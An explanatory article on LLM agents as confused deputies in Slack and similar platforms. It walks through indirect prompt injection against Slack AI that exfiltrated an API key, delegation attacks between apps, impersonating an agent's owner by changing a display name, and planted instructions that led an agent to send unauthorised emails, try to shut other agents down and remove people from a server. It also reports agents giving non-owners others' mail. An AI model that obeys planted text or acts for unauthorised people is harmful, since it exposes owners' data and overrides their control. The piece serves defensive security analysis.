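# Language model agents as confused deputies in workplace collaboration platforms

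## The confused deputy problem and shared workspaces

A confused deputy is a computer program that uses its authority for someone who lacks that authority, because that person's request led it to. The term comes from 1980s computer security and has come back into use with language model agents, programs in which a large language model reads a request in ordinary language and calls other software to carry it out.

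Companies now put such agents into the platforms where staff work together. Slack is a messaging service organised into channels, Microsoft 365 combines email, documents and chat, and ServiceNow handles internal requests such as IT faults and personnel matters. An agent there can often reach many company systems, and it takes requests from many people with different rights. An intern and a finance director may write to the same agent in the same channel. The confused deputy problem arises when the intern can use the agent to get something they could not get directly.

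### Hardy's compiler

The standard example is a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's source code into a form the machine can run. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), told what he called a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It went like this:

1. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory named SYSX. The engineers wanted to know which language features customers used, so they had the compiler write statistics to a file there, (SYSX)STAT. To make that possible they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
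2. The compiler also offered debugging output. A customer who wanted it typed the name of a file when starting the compiler, and the output went to that file.
3. Tymshare's billing records sat in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned this name and supplied it as the file for debugging output.
4. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had its license, opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

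The permission check passed because the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write in SYSX, not whether the customer could. According to Hardy, the compiler ran with both the rights of the customer who started it and the additional rights granted by its license. It should have used the license to write the statistics and the customer's rights to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given write.

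Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could not refuse file names in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse names in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory, and because the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote this part of the compiler. A ban on (SYSX)BILL alone would leave every other sensitive file exposed. The code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when someone later gave the compiler a new right for an unrelated purpose.

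Shrinking the compiler's rights would limit the damage without removing the confusion. Suppose the engineers had replaced the license for the whole directory with permission to write only to (SYSX)STAT. The billing records would be safe, but a customer could still name (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file and wreck the statistics, which is why Hardy warned anyone attempting a fix to remember that this file needs protection too. The compiler needs the right to (SYSX)STAT to do its job, so even the smallest workable set of rights includes one that a customer can misdirect. Requiring both customer and compiler to hold the right to every file the compiler writes would not help either, because customers have no right to the statistics file and the compiler could no longer record statistics.

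Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" to specify which of its two authorities it was using. That would have stopped the overwrite. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system controlled other things besides files, each with its own mechanism. By then, the rule for when a program could open a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

### Access lists, ambient authority and capabilities

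Tymshare's arrangement belongs to a family of access-control designs that still dominates computing. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) supplied much of the vocabulary for these designs. A *principal* is an entity to which a system grants rights and which people can therefore hold accountable. An *access-control list* is attached to an object, such as a file, and lists the principals who may use it. When a program requests the object by name, the system checks whether the principal behind the program is on the list, then allows or refuses access.

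Under such a scheme, the program never has to show a particular right. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) named this *ambient authority*, meaning authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, in which each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. A program that can enter many doors on behalf of many people has no way to indicate which person it is entering a given door for.

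Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles bear on the case. *Least authority* (they wrote "least privilege") is the rule that a program should hold only the rights its present task needs. *Complete mediation* is the rule that the system must check every access to every object. Tymshare's system did check the damaging write, as complete mediation requires. But Saltzer and Schroeder's rule also requires a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request, which Tymshare's system lacked. The operating system could identify only the compiler as the source, not the customer.

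Hardy's answer was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. The engineers would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would have handed over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, as customers did at Tymshare. The compiler would then have used the engineers' capability for statistics and the customer's for debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to hand over, even if they knew the file was called (SYSX)BILL. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority". They trace the original accident to its absence, because one party supplied the name, another supplied the right, and the compiler combined the two.

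Even a program with distinct capabilities can become a confused deputy if it tries each one until one works, as Miller and colleagues point out. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved, for a small formal programming language, that capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy attack. Capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker explicitly gives the deputy a reference to the target, but they can miss attacks in which the attacker designates the target only implicitly, for example by supplying a number that the deputy uses to choose among its own files. A plain-language request is more like that number than like a reference, which makes capabilities a weaker solution for agents.

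### The condition in symbols

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, states the problem in a form that fits a compiler and an agent equally well. A right is a pair (*o*, *r*), an operation on a resource, such as writing to the billing file. Priv(*p*) is the set of rights that principal *p* holds. A confused deputy occurs when there is a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a right (*o*, *r*) such that

- (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*): the user lacks the right;
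- (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*): the deputy has it;
- *U* sends *D* a request;
- as a consequence of the request, *D* performs *o* on *r*.

With the customer as *U*, the compiler as *D* and (write, (SYSX)BILL) as the right, all four lines hold.

Read literally, these definitions cover too much. In every ordinary run, the compiler responded to the customer's request by writing to (SYSX)STAT, a file the customer could not write to, and nobody would call that an attack. The difference is that the engineers had chosen (SYSX)STAT as a target, while the customer chose (SYSX)BILL. Gallo adds designation to the definition later in the same paper, and Rajani and colleagues exempt code that has expressly agreed to act on another's behalf. This exemption matters in an office, where a helpdesk agent that unlocks an employee's account uses a right the employee lacks, as the company intended when it installed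 the agent. The four lines help identify possible cases, but whether the deputy is confused depends on whether someone entitled to decide had agreed to that use of the right.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an employee asks an agent to show the salaries of all staff. The permissions form a set **R** of pairs, each meaning that the first party may access the second. **R** includes (agent, HR database), because the agent also does administrative work for the personnel department, but it does not include (employee, HR database).

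The model receives the employee's message and writes a query for the salary table. The software around the model runs the query under the agent's account. The database confirms that this account may read the table and returns the rows, which the agent posts as its answer. The agent used its own authority to follow the employee's instruction. The only check that ran gave the correct result, as at Tymshare, but nothing checked whether the employee was allowed to read the table.

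Better authentication would not have helped, since the employee is logged in and correctly identified. Siu and colleagues class the case as a failure of "source authorization", yet their formal test for that property checks only whether the source of an instruction is authenticated, and this employee would pass it. The case fails a separate test, which is whether (employee, HR database) belongs to **R**.

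### The parts of a workplace agent

To see where such a test could go, it helps to take an agent apart. Its centre is the model, which receives text and produces text. Siu and colleagues write the agent's next action as

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, **Tr**ₜ₋₁, **M**ₜ),

where *f* is the model, *p* the user's request, **Tr**ₜ₋₁ the record of earlier actions and their results, and **M**ₜ the agent's memory. The tilde means that the action is a sample from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can lead to different actions. The rights of the person who wrote *p* do not appear among the inputs. A developer can describe them in the prompt, but there they are more text for the model to interpret, with no guarantee that the action will respect them.

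The model acts through *tools*, which are functions such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message. Developers give the model descriptions of the available tools, and it outputs a *tool call*, a structured request to run one of them with particular values. A host program runs the call and returns the result to the model as text. These tools can give the model access to many of a company's systems. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists Google Calendar, Google Drive, Slack and SharePoint among the apps that a builder can add, along with connections that the builder's company has written itself.

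A tool call needs *credentials*, the tokens or passwords that a connected system accepts as proof of identity, and the host program normally holds them. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review that draws on 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write that "the model proposes". Something else has to decide whether the proposed action is permissible. They worry more generally that the party choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the call may all be different.

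The *channel* is where requests come in and answers go out. Everyone who can read it is the agent's audience, and vendors differ on whose rights should apply when members have different rights. *Memory* carries instructions, preferences and summaries from one task to the next, and sometimes from one person to another. Siu and colleagues imagine a cooking assistant that stores one user's grocery budget and mentions it to another user in a later session, revealing private information even though no one asked for anything improper.

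How exposed an agent is to the confused deputy problem depends heavily on whose credentials the host program uses. There are three common arrangements.

The agent can have a *service account*, an account in the connected system that belongs to the agent. In OpenAI's product this falls under "agent-owned account", a shared connection that lets people run the agent without signing in. Everyone who can address the agent then uses the same rights. If those rights exceed some users' own, the first two lines of Gallo's condition are true before anyone sends the agent a message.

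The agent can instead use the *requester's credentials*. Microsoft offers this option in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. A person who triggers a tool signs in to the connected service if necessary, and the action runs under that person's identity and fails if they lack permission. During the request, Priv(*D*) shrinks to Priv(*U*), at least for that tool, so the salary query fails.

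In the remaining arrangement, the agent runs on the *credentials of whoever set it up*. For example, a manager might build an agent, connect it to a database with a personal login and share it with the team. Microsoft warns that users may then retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. This can easily happen by accident, because the maker tests the agent, finds that it works and may never consider how it will behave for other users. OpenAI advises builders who choose a shared connection to use a service account where possible, and to avoid a personal one unless they understand the risks.

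Copilot Studio lets agents use either the maker's or the end user's credentials by default, but an administrator can forbid use of the maker's. Every tool call then needs a live, signed-in user, so agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents in Slack generally rely on shared connections or ones the builder configured, because Slack cannot pause a run while somebody signs in. Agents in shared channels, where readers' rights are likely to differ most, therefore tend to use connections that ignore those differences. Some designs combine the two approaches. OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* describes an assistant that works through connections set up by an administrator and, for some requests, asks the person to approve the use of apps connected to their own account.

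### Open requests and planted text

A person with few access rights can steer an agent in two ways, which require different defences. One is to ask openly, as the employee who wanted the salary table did. The message may be a polite question from someone who does not know that the table is off limits, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording would not flag it.

The other route is to leave text where the agent will later read it, in a document, an email, a support ticket or a calendar entry. When someone else gives the agent an innocent task that involves reading that text, the model follows it as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. Surapani and colleagues describe an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains instructions to make a payment or forward data. The agent passes these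 to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and carries out the transfer, and it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the request.

Planted text is hard to define, let alone block, because an agent is sometimes right to follow outside text. If a user tells an agent to cook from an online recipe, the agent ought to use the recipe's oven temperature. Siu and colleagues therefore call something an indirect injection only if the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The second requirement seems right for workplaces, but the first fits them less well, because the planted text may come from a colleague who has a valid login and permission to edit the shared document but no authority to direct the agent of the person reading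 it.

Using the requester's credentials closes the open route but not this one. Suppose the finance director asks for a summary of a document that an intern has edited. The agent runs with the director's rights, as it should, but the intern can now use those rights through text in the document. In Gallo's terms, the intern is *U*, and all four lines can hold again.

In principle, a system can handle an open request by identifying the requester and checking that person's permissions before the tool call runs. Handling planted text requires determining which of the many passages in the model's context led to the call. Siu and colleagues assume an ideal function that does this, but acknowledge that a perfect version may not exist because the answer lies inside a neural network and has to be inferred.

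Surapani and colleagues list three differences between the agent's case and Hardy's, including that the agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the wording of the prompt. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time a customer named it, whereas an agent may refuse the salary request once and grant it the next time, or refuse one phrasing and accept another. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence that an agent will behave well than it would be for a compiler. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a model's output should be treated as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself.

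Authority is also spread more widely than it was at Tymshare, where the customer, the compiler and the files were all on one machine, and the operating system had at least started the compiler on the customer's behalf. A workplace agent's authority passes through people, the company that deploys the agent, the host program, perhaps other agents, and services belonging to other firms. The last service in the chain may receive only a valid token. *ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper from HP Laboratories, argued that access lists cannot produce correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because the information needed for the decision is lost as messages pass from one principal to the next.

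The last difference, which applies only to planted text, is that the hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response, whereas a conventional attacker would have to call the program directly. The employee who asks for the salary table is doing much what Hardy's customer did. Both name something that is off limits to them but that the program can reach.

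## Apps and AI assistants in Slack, 2022 to 2026

Slack had confused deputies before it had language model agents. A company can add *apps* to its Slack workspace. These are programs that outside developers write and run on their own servers. By 2022, many apps accepted commands as chat messages and carried them out in email, code or social media accounts.

### Third-party apps in 2022

*Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2022) examined how Slack and Microsoft Teams control such apps. The researchers could not read the apps' code, which stays on the developers' servers, so they set up private workspaces with only themselves as members and tried each way an app can interact with people or other apps.

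Both platforms checked permissions at two levels. First, an app requests *scopes*, which are broad permissions such as reading messages in private channels. It gets them through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service access to an account on another without sharing the password. Some scopes let the app act under its own name, while others let it act as the user, so that its messages appear to come from that person. Second, the platform checks access when the app tries to use a scope. In Slack, an app with the scope for private channels can read a particular channel only if a member has added the app to it.

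Chen and colleagues found gaps in this second level. An app that could send messages as a user could send them anywhere the user could, including to other apps, and neither platform let the user restrict where. This violated the principle of least authority, since an app that only needed to notify a few colleagues could also send commands to other apps. Teams also did not distinguish a person's own messages from those an app sent in that person's name. Slack made this distinction for messages but not for emoji reactions, which some apps also treat as commands.

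These gaps allowed what the paper calls delegation attacks. Suppose a user has installed a hostile app that may send messages as the user and an honest app that can merge changes into the user's code repository. The hostile app messages the honest one in the user's name, and the honest one merges the code with the user's authority. Nothing checks whether the user made the request. In Gallo's notation, the hostile app is *U*, the honest app is *D*, and the right is merging code.

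The researchers carried out these attacks on five real apps. They sent emails, merged code, ran automated workflows, reposted tweets and wrote to visitors on a company's website, each time through the victim's accounts. The code repository app asked for confirmation before a merge, but it accepted the answer as another chat message, which the hostile app could also send, so the check did not protect the user. Chen and colleagues compare their attacks, which reached the user's accounts on other services, with confused deputy attacks on Android phones, which usually aim to obtain more of the user's data.

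To estimate how many apps were exposed, they collected the permissions of 2,460 Slack apps and 1,304 Teams apps from the official directories in 2021:

| Platform | Apps | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | 1,493 (61%) | Apps that might act on a forged message, because they ask to read workspace data |
| Slack | 563 (23%) | Apps with enough permission to attack another app |
| Teams | 427 (33%) | Apps that take typed commands |

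These are counts of permissions, and the researchers tested only a few apps by hand. They called the first figure a worst-case estimate, because some of those apps may reject messages from other apps or never do anything sensitive in response. The second figure covers apps that could attack, and the researchers did not claim that any were malicious.

In another of their attacks, the deputy was Slack itself. When a user's private notes contained a link to a message, Slack fetched that message with the user's rights and showed its text as a preview. An app with permission to read the notes could then read the preview, even if the linked message came from a private channel the app could not access. Slack checked that the user could see the original message, but not that the app could. Of the 1,640 Slack apps that did not ask to read private channels, only 11 had the permissions needed to read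 them by this route or a similar one.

The paper also reports that two Slack apps could register the same typed command, and that Slack then passed it to whichever app the workspace had installed last. A user trying to start a video call could therefore end up in an impostor's meeting. This fault differs from the confused deputy problem, in which the right program acts for the wrong party, because the request goes to the wrong program.

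Chen and colleagues reported their findings to both companies, which confirmed that the attacks worked. In a shorter account that October, they wrote that Slack acknowledged the fault involving private messages. The companies did not class the other attacks as vulnerabilities, because they regarded the workspace as a trusted environment, expected administrators to manage apps properly, and assumed that an attacker would first have to trick somebody into installing an app. The last point is fair, and the researchers' own scenario starts with such a trick. But treating the workspace as trusted ignores the differences in rights between members, and the researchers point out that the attacker could be a curious insider.

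Both platforms have since tightened their permissions. Microsoft's change is the most relevant to the delegation attacks. According to Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*, users under the default policy can no longer let an app read and write Teams chats on their behalf without an administrator's approval. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) scheduled this change for October and November 2025. The change left existing consents in force and did not affect organisations with their own policies. It makes it harder for a malicious app to gain access, but a legitimate app that receives a message still has to determine who actually sent it.

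Slack users once had to accept every permission an app requested or do without the app, which Hernandez (2026) described as "all or nothing" in *Give users the power to choose*. Since March 2026, developers have been able to mark some permissions as optional, and users can decline those (Slack, *Optional scopes have landed*, 2026). But because developers decide which permissions to mark, a hostile developer can mark none.

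The other change limits bulk reading. Under Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), new installations of commercial apps that have not passed review for Slack's app directory can request channel history only once a minute and receive at most 15 messages each time. Slack gave the growing power of AI systems as a reason. Apps that a company builds for its own use, including AI agents, are exempt and can fetch up to 1,000 messages per request, at 50 or more requests a minute. Slack's *Manage app approval for your workspace* states that members can install apps without an owner's approval unless the owner changes the setting. This default has not changed since 2022.

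### Slack AI in 2024

Slack AI, Slack's own assistant, answers members' questions about the messages in their workspace. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor published *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, which showed that an ordinary member could influence the answers other people received.

When a member asked a question, Slack AI searched for relevant messages and gave them to the model along with the question. The search covered the member's private channels and every public channel in the workspace, including those the member had never joined. An attacker with an ordinary member account could create a public channel and post text in it. That text could then reach the model when somebody else asked a question, even if that person didn't know the channel existed. While answering, the assistant could also read that person's private channels, which the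 attacker could not access.

PromptArmor demonstrated this with a developer who kept an API key, a secret string that programs use to log in to a service, in a private channel with no other members. An attacker had posted an instruction in a public channel. When the developer asked Slack AI for the key, the model received both messages and followed the attacker's instruction. Its answer contained a link that would send the key to the attacker's website if the developer clicked it.

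The assistant had used the developer's reading rights to follow the attacker's instruction. The permission checks on reading worked correctly, because the developer was allowed to see both the key and the public channel. No check covered whether a stranger could use a message to control where private data went. Hardy's customer also misused a program by choosing where its output should go, but the compiler completed the damage alone, while Slack AI needed the developer's click.

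The developer would have struggled to trace the cause, because the citations Slack AI attached to its answer pointed only to the developer's own private channel. In a second demonstration, a user asked about a colleague's messages and received a phishing link, and that answer did cite the attacker's message. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly random, which makes them a poor way to find out whose text shaped an answer.

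On 14 August, the day PromptArmor reported to the company, Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that an attacker without a Slack account could now plant instructions in a document and wait for an employee to upload it. PromptArmor had not tried this attack because its tests predated the change.

Slack asked for more information and then, on 19 August, replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said that all members can search and view messages in public channels, and added, "This is intended behavior." The reply addressed who may read public messages, but PromptArmor had complained about what those messages could make the assistant do with private ones.

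PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) described a scenario in which, "under very limited and specific circumstances", someone with an account in the same workspace could phish users for certain data. Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It did not explain how the patch worked or name PromptArmor. The trade publication SC Media could not get direct confirmation that Slack's statement and PromptArmor's findings were about the same fault, though the dates match.

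Slack now states that its AI features use only data that the member asking can access at the time of the request. This rule blocks open requests for other people's private messages, but it would not have stopped PromptArmor's attack, because the developer in that attack had access to everything the assistant read. Slack lists further protections against planted text, including filters for suspicious links and ways of arranging the prompt to reduce the risk of injection. Administrators can switch off the content safety filters, which Slack says can block legitimate requests such as searches for security information, but the other protections stay on. It is hard to judge from outside how well these defences work, and Adversa AI's *Slack AI Agent Security Risks*, a rating by a security vendor, notes that they have not been independently verified since the patch.

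### Two production agents in 2026

Slack AI mostly answered questions about content in Slack. The agents that companies now add to Slack also act in other systems, where Slack's permissions do not apply. Slack offers developers a search function that returns only what the person asking may see, but it covers only Slack's own messages and files, so developers need another way to enforce permissions in GitHub or a database. Keycard, a vendor of identity software, explains in its post *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent* that when a message triggers an agent, Slack identifies the user who wrote it but supplies no credential that another system would accept. The developer must match each Slack user to the right account in every connected system, but can avoid that work by giving the agent a single service account with broad rights.

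*Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at the 2026 hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes what happened when testers attacked two such agents for a month. Saturday helped staff with IT and security, and DevBot assisted developers. Both were in production, and they were connected to email, Jira (a system for tracking tasks), GitHub, Zoom and internal knowledge bases. Beede works for Life360, which makes a location-sharing app for families, but the abstract does not name the company whose agents the testers attacked.

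The abstract lists five findings. It describes the faults more fully than their causes, so some entries in the middle columns below are inferences.

| Finding | Authority used | Absent check | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents acted through over-privileged service accounts | The service account's | Did the requester have this right? | Confused deputy |
| Other employees' Gmail and Zoom data leaked in shared threads | Unclear; perhaps another employee's connection | Could the requester, and everyone in the thread, see this data? | Confused deputy or wrong audience |
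| GitHub access continued after a user disconnected it | The withdrawn permission, or another credential | Was the permission still in force? | Failed revocation |
| Prompt injection led to tool misuse and exposed part of a service account's credentials | The agent's access to its tools | Could the author of the text direct this tool? Did the output contain secrets? | Confused deputy, plus exposure of a secret |
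| An agent posted a phishing message to an all-staff channel | The agent's right to post there | Could the requester post there in the agent's name? | Confused deputy |

The service accounts are the clearest example of a confused deputy and the closest to Hardy's compiler. Beede calls them over-privileged, but giving them fewer rights would only limit the damage, as at Tymshare. An agent that serves a whole department still needs rights that some of its members lack.

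The leak in shared threads could have happened in two ways. Suppose Ana has connected her Gmail account to the agent, and Ben writes in the same thread. If Ben asks a question and the agent answers from Ana's mailbox, it has used Ana's authority for Ben and is a confused deputy. If Ana asks and the agent posts the answer in the thread, it has used her authority for her own request but exposed her data to Ben. Beede calls these "context-confusion attacks", which suggests that somebody provoked the leak, as in the first case. Running each request with the requester's own rights would prevent the first kind of leak but not the second.

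The GitHub finding need not involve a second person, because the agent kept its access after a user withdrew permission. GitHub would normally reject a token that it had revoked, so either the disconnection never reached GitHub or the agent had another credential. Chen and colleagues found something similar in 2022. When a user removed an app from Teams, the app kept its permission to send messages as that user, because the permission belonged to the user's Microsoft account and not to Teams. In Slack, a message that an app had scheduled before its removal still went out. Such leftover access gives a deputy rights that the owner believes are gone, though it is not itself a confused deputy failure.

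Disclosing a credential can be worse than misusing a tool, because someone who obtains a complete credential can log in directly, bypassing the agent and any checks around it. Only the host program needs the credentials, so keeping them out of the model's text and out of reach of its tools would prevent most leaks of this kind. Beede reports only a "partial" disclosure and does not say whether the exposed part was usable.

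Whether the phishing message fits the definition depends on what the tester could already do. If the company let only a few people post to all staff, as some do, the tester used the agent's right to post. If anyone could post there, the tester could have sent the same text under their own name and gained only the use of the agent's name, which employees may have had good reason to trust if the sender was the company's security assistant. In either case, the tester had no right to address all staff *as the agent*. This message went to the whole company at once, whereas the phishing link in PromptArmor's demonstration reached only the person who had asked a question.

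The abstract appears to be the only public account of the test. It shows that agents in daily use had these faults, which Chen and colleagues could not show with workspaces they had built for testing. But it does not establish how common the faults are. Beede calls them "systemic", but two agents are a small basis for that if the word refers to Slack agents in general. The abstract also does not give the number of attempts, name the models behind the agents or mention any repairs. The missing number of attempts is a serious gap, because the phishing message may have worked at once or only after weeks of trying.

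Some outside evidence suggests that broad service accounts are not limited to one company. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, describes conversations that a speaker named Brandel had with start-ups from the Y Combinator investment programme. Brandel repeatedly found them assuming that an agent should act with a service's permissions because it runs on a server.

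## The Agents of Chaos study: agents that took orders from people who did not own them

Beede's abstract leaves out what the testers asked for and how the agents replied. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) supplies that detail for a different set of agents, because many of its chat logs are online. The study gave six agents wide powers over their own computers and email accounts, and twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to break them.

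### Six agents on two chat servers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install as a personal assistant. Its host program, the gateway, receives a message from a chat service, adds the chat history and a list of permitted tools, and passes everything to a model. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) examined OpenClaw's code as it stood that February and describes OpenClaw as highly representative of current agents, because companies often imitate such projects or build directly on their code.

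Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account, and access to a private server on Discord, a chat service with channels like Slack's. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any command on their machines, sometimes with administrator rights, and could edit the files that held their memory and instructions. OpenClaw adds these files to the prompt at every turn.

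In the paper, an agent's *owner* is the person who sets it up and controls its machine and permissions. Everyone else who talks to the agent is a *non-owner*. This distinction is cruder than in a company, where most people who write to an agent have some rights and lack others. The prompt stated who the owner was, but the researchers had placed no restrictions on tools, so whether a non-owner's request went through depended largely on the model.

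### Requests that looked ordinary

In case 2 of the paper's sixteen cases, a non-owner asked Doug and Mira to list the files on their machines, show the files' contents, create and transfer files, and hand over emails. The agents did most of this without their owner's involvement or consent. According to Shapira and colleagues, the agents generally carried out any task that did not look harmful, even one with no clear purpose and no benefit to the owner.

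The largest disclosure in this case came from Ash. Another non-owner, a researcher, had sent Ash an email that got lost. The researcher complained about how Ash handled the problem, claimed to be short of time, and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash returned a file of 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text of the messages, Ash supplied the bodies of nine unrelated ones.

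All four lines of Gallo's condition hold here. The researcher had no right to read the mailbox, Ash did, the researcher made a request, and Ash read the mailbox because of it. Ash used its own account, and nothing checked whether the researcher was allowed to see the mail. Some of the file requests to Doug and Mira are less clear cases, since the agents' owner had put them on a server where other people were supposed to talk to them. But nobody had agreed that Ash should give out other people's correspondence.

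Case 3 tested whether an agent would protect sensitive details that nobody had marked as secret. The researchers set up an agent, Jarvis, to manage an invented owner's mailbox and planted personal information in the emails. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked directly for the Social Security number contained in one of the emails, but when asked for the emails themselves, it returned that message in full, including the Social Security number and a bank account number. Jarvis had first listed only six emails. When asked to check, it found 18, and one of the additional emails contained a personal secret about somebody else.

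When the researchers were planting the information, they told Jarvis to email it to fictional people. Jarvis refused to send the Social Security number then too, so they sent it by hand. Jarvis therefore refused to send the number for its own operators, but later gave it to an outsider. This suggests that its refusals depended much more on whether a request mentioned something sensitive than on who was asking. A rule about who could read the mailbox would have blocked the first list of emails without requiring Jarvis to recognise which of them were sensitive.

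### A display name as proof of ownership

In case 8, a researcher who did not own Ash repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again. This failed in the same channel because a Discord account's user ID stays the same when its display name changes, and Ash detected that the ID was still the researcher's.

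The impersonation worked in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and treated the display name and tone of the messages as enough evidence of ownership. On the impostor's orders, Ash began preparing to shut itself down, wiped the files that held its memory and instructions, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

Better authentication would have helped here, unlike in the salary-table example. Ash did apply a rule that only Chris could give certain orders, but it identified Chris by a label that any user can edit. It did not compare the sender's fixed ID with the owner's.

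Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions so that the agent can recognise its owner in any channel. That would help, but the model would still have to compare the sender's ID with the owner's. The gateway could do this in ordinary code before the model sees the message.

Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded. A tester who stopped after the attempt in the first channel would have concluded that Ash could tell its owner from an impostor. After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same method to make Ash email its contacts an invented accusation against someone (case 11). Other participants were asking about the message within minutes.

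### Confirmation from the wrong person

In Case 1, a non-owner who was not impersonating anyone asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email set-up instead, and twice asked the non-owner to confirm before going ahead. Chris, who had to reinstall the software, learned of the reset afterwards. It did not delete the email, which Chris could still see in the mailbox on the provider's website.

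Chen and colleagues had found a similar fault in the Slack app that merges code. Asking for confirmation protects an owner only if the owner has to give it, but this app asked for confirmation and accepted it from the hostile app.

In Case 10, a non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for the Discord server and to store a link to them in its memory. The rules were in a document that the non-owner could still edit. The non-owner later planted harmful instructions in the document and told Ash to consult it. Ash then tried to get other agents to shut down, sent unauthorised emails and used its own power to remove people from the server. It also gave the link to another agent without being told to.

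The first version of the paper reported that Ash readily complied. In a revised version on their website, Shapira and colleagues write that Ash refused about half the time, but that the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal and Ash eventually complied in every case. The failure therefore looks less automatic but not much less dangerous, since an attacker can also try again.

The remaining harmful cases have less to do with access. In one, a non-owner filled the owner's email storage with large attachments. In another, a researcher whom Ash had named in a public post used Ash's apologies to get larger and larger concessions, until Ash agreed to leave the server. Chris ended this with a single message telling Ash it could stay.

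### What the agents refused

The paper also describes five cases in which the attacks failed, at least in part.

In case 12, a researcher tried to make an agent publish a fake system notice that would have tricked other agents into revealing their identifiers. The agent decoded the hidden part of the text, identified it as an attempt to steal data, and refused. It also rejected instructions inside an image and more than 14 variations of messages that imitated administrator commands. In case 13, Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after the researcher described the task as a harmless exercise.

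Jarvis gave away the contents of a mailbox in case 3, but in case 14 it refused to change a bank account number in the stored emails. Jarvis shared storage with the mail server, as the researcher pointed out, so it may well have been able to edit the files directly. Jarvis replied that it would work with email only through the interface meant for that purpose.

In case 15, a researcher wrote to Doug and Mira from a personal email address, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, then asked for confirmation through Andy's Discord account and accepted the reply as proof. Shapira and colleagues call this circular, since a thief in control of the account would have given the same reply. The criticism is right, but trusting a registered account was still better than trusting an unknown email address. The agents had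 no independent way to reach Andy, and he would have had to provide one.

In Case 16, a non-owner asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although both used the same model and had the same owner. When the two agents later discussed the request in a shared channel, Doug warned that it was part of an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests. The researchers found no lasting record of this policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

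Most of these refusals concerned requests that are recognisably wrong whoever makes them, such as forging an email or altering someone's bank details. The agents did much worse when a request was ordinary and wrong only because of who made it, as with the salary table. However, Ash did refer the non-owner in case 8 to Chris, and Doug refused to arrange a meeting with Andy for a non-owner, although the agent revealed Andy's private email address while refusing.

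### Which failures are fundamental

Shapira and colleagues distinguish failures that better engineering could probably fix from those that may require a different kind of agent. They place prompt injection in the second group, for the following reasons:

1. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text it processes.
2. It therefore has no reliable way to tell a genuine instruction from text that merely looks like one, or to verify who wrote it.
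3. A statement in the prompt about who owns the agent does not solve this, because the model cannot check a sender's claim to be that person.

"Agents of Chaos" concludes that prompt injection is "a structural feature, not a fixable bug", even if developers add authentication. Its examples are the rules document in case 10 and the impersonation in case 8.

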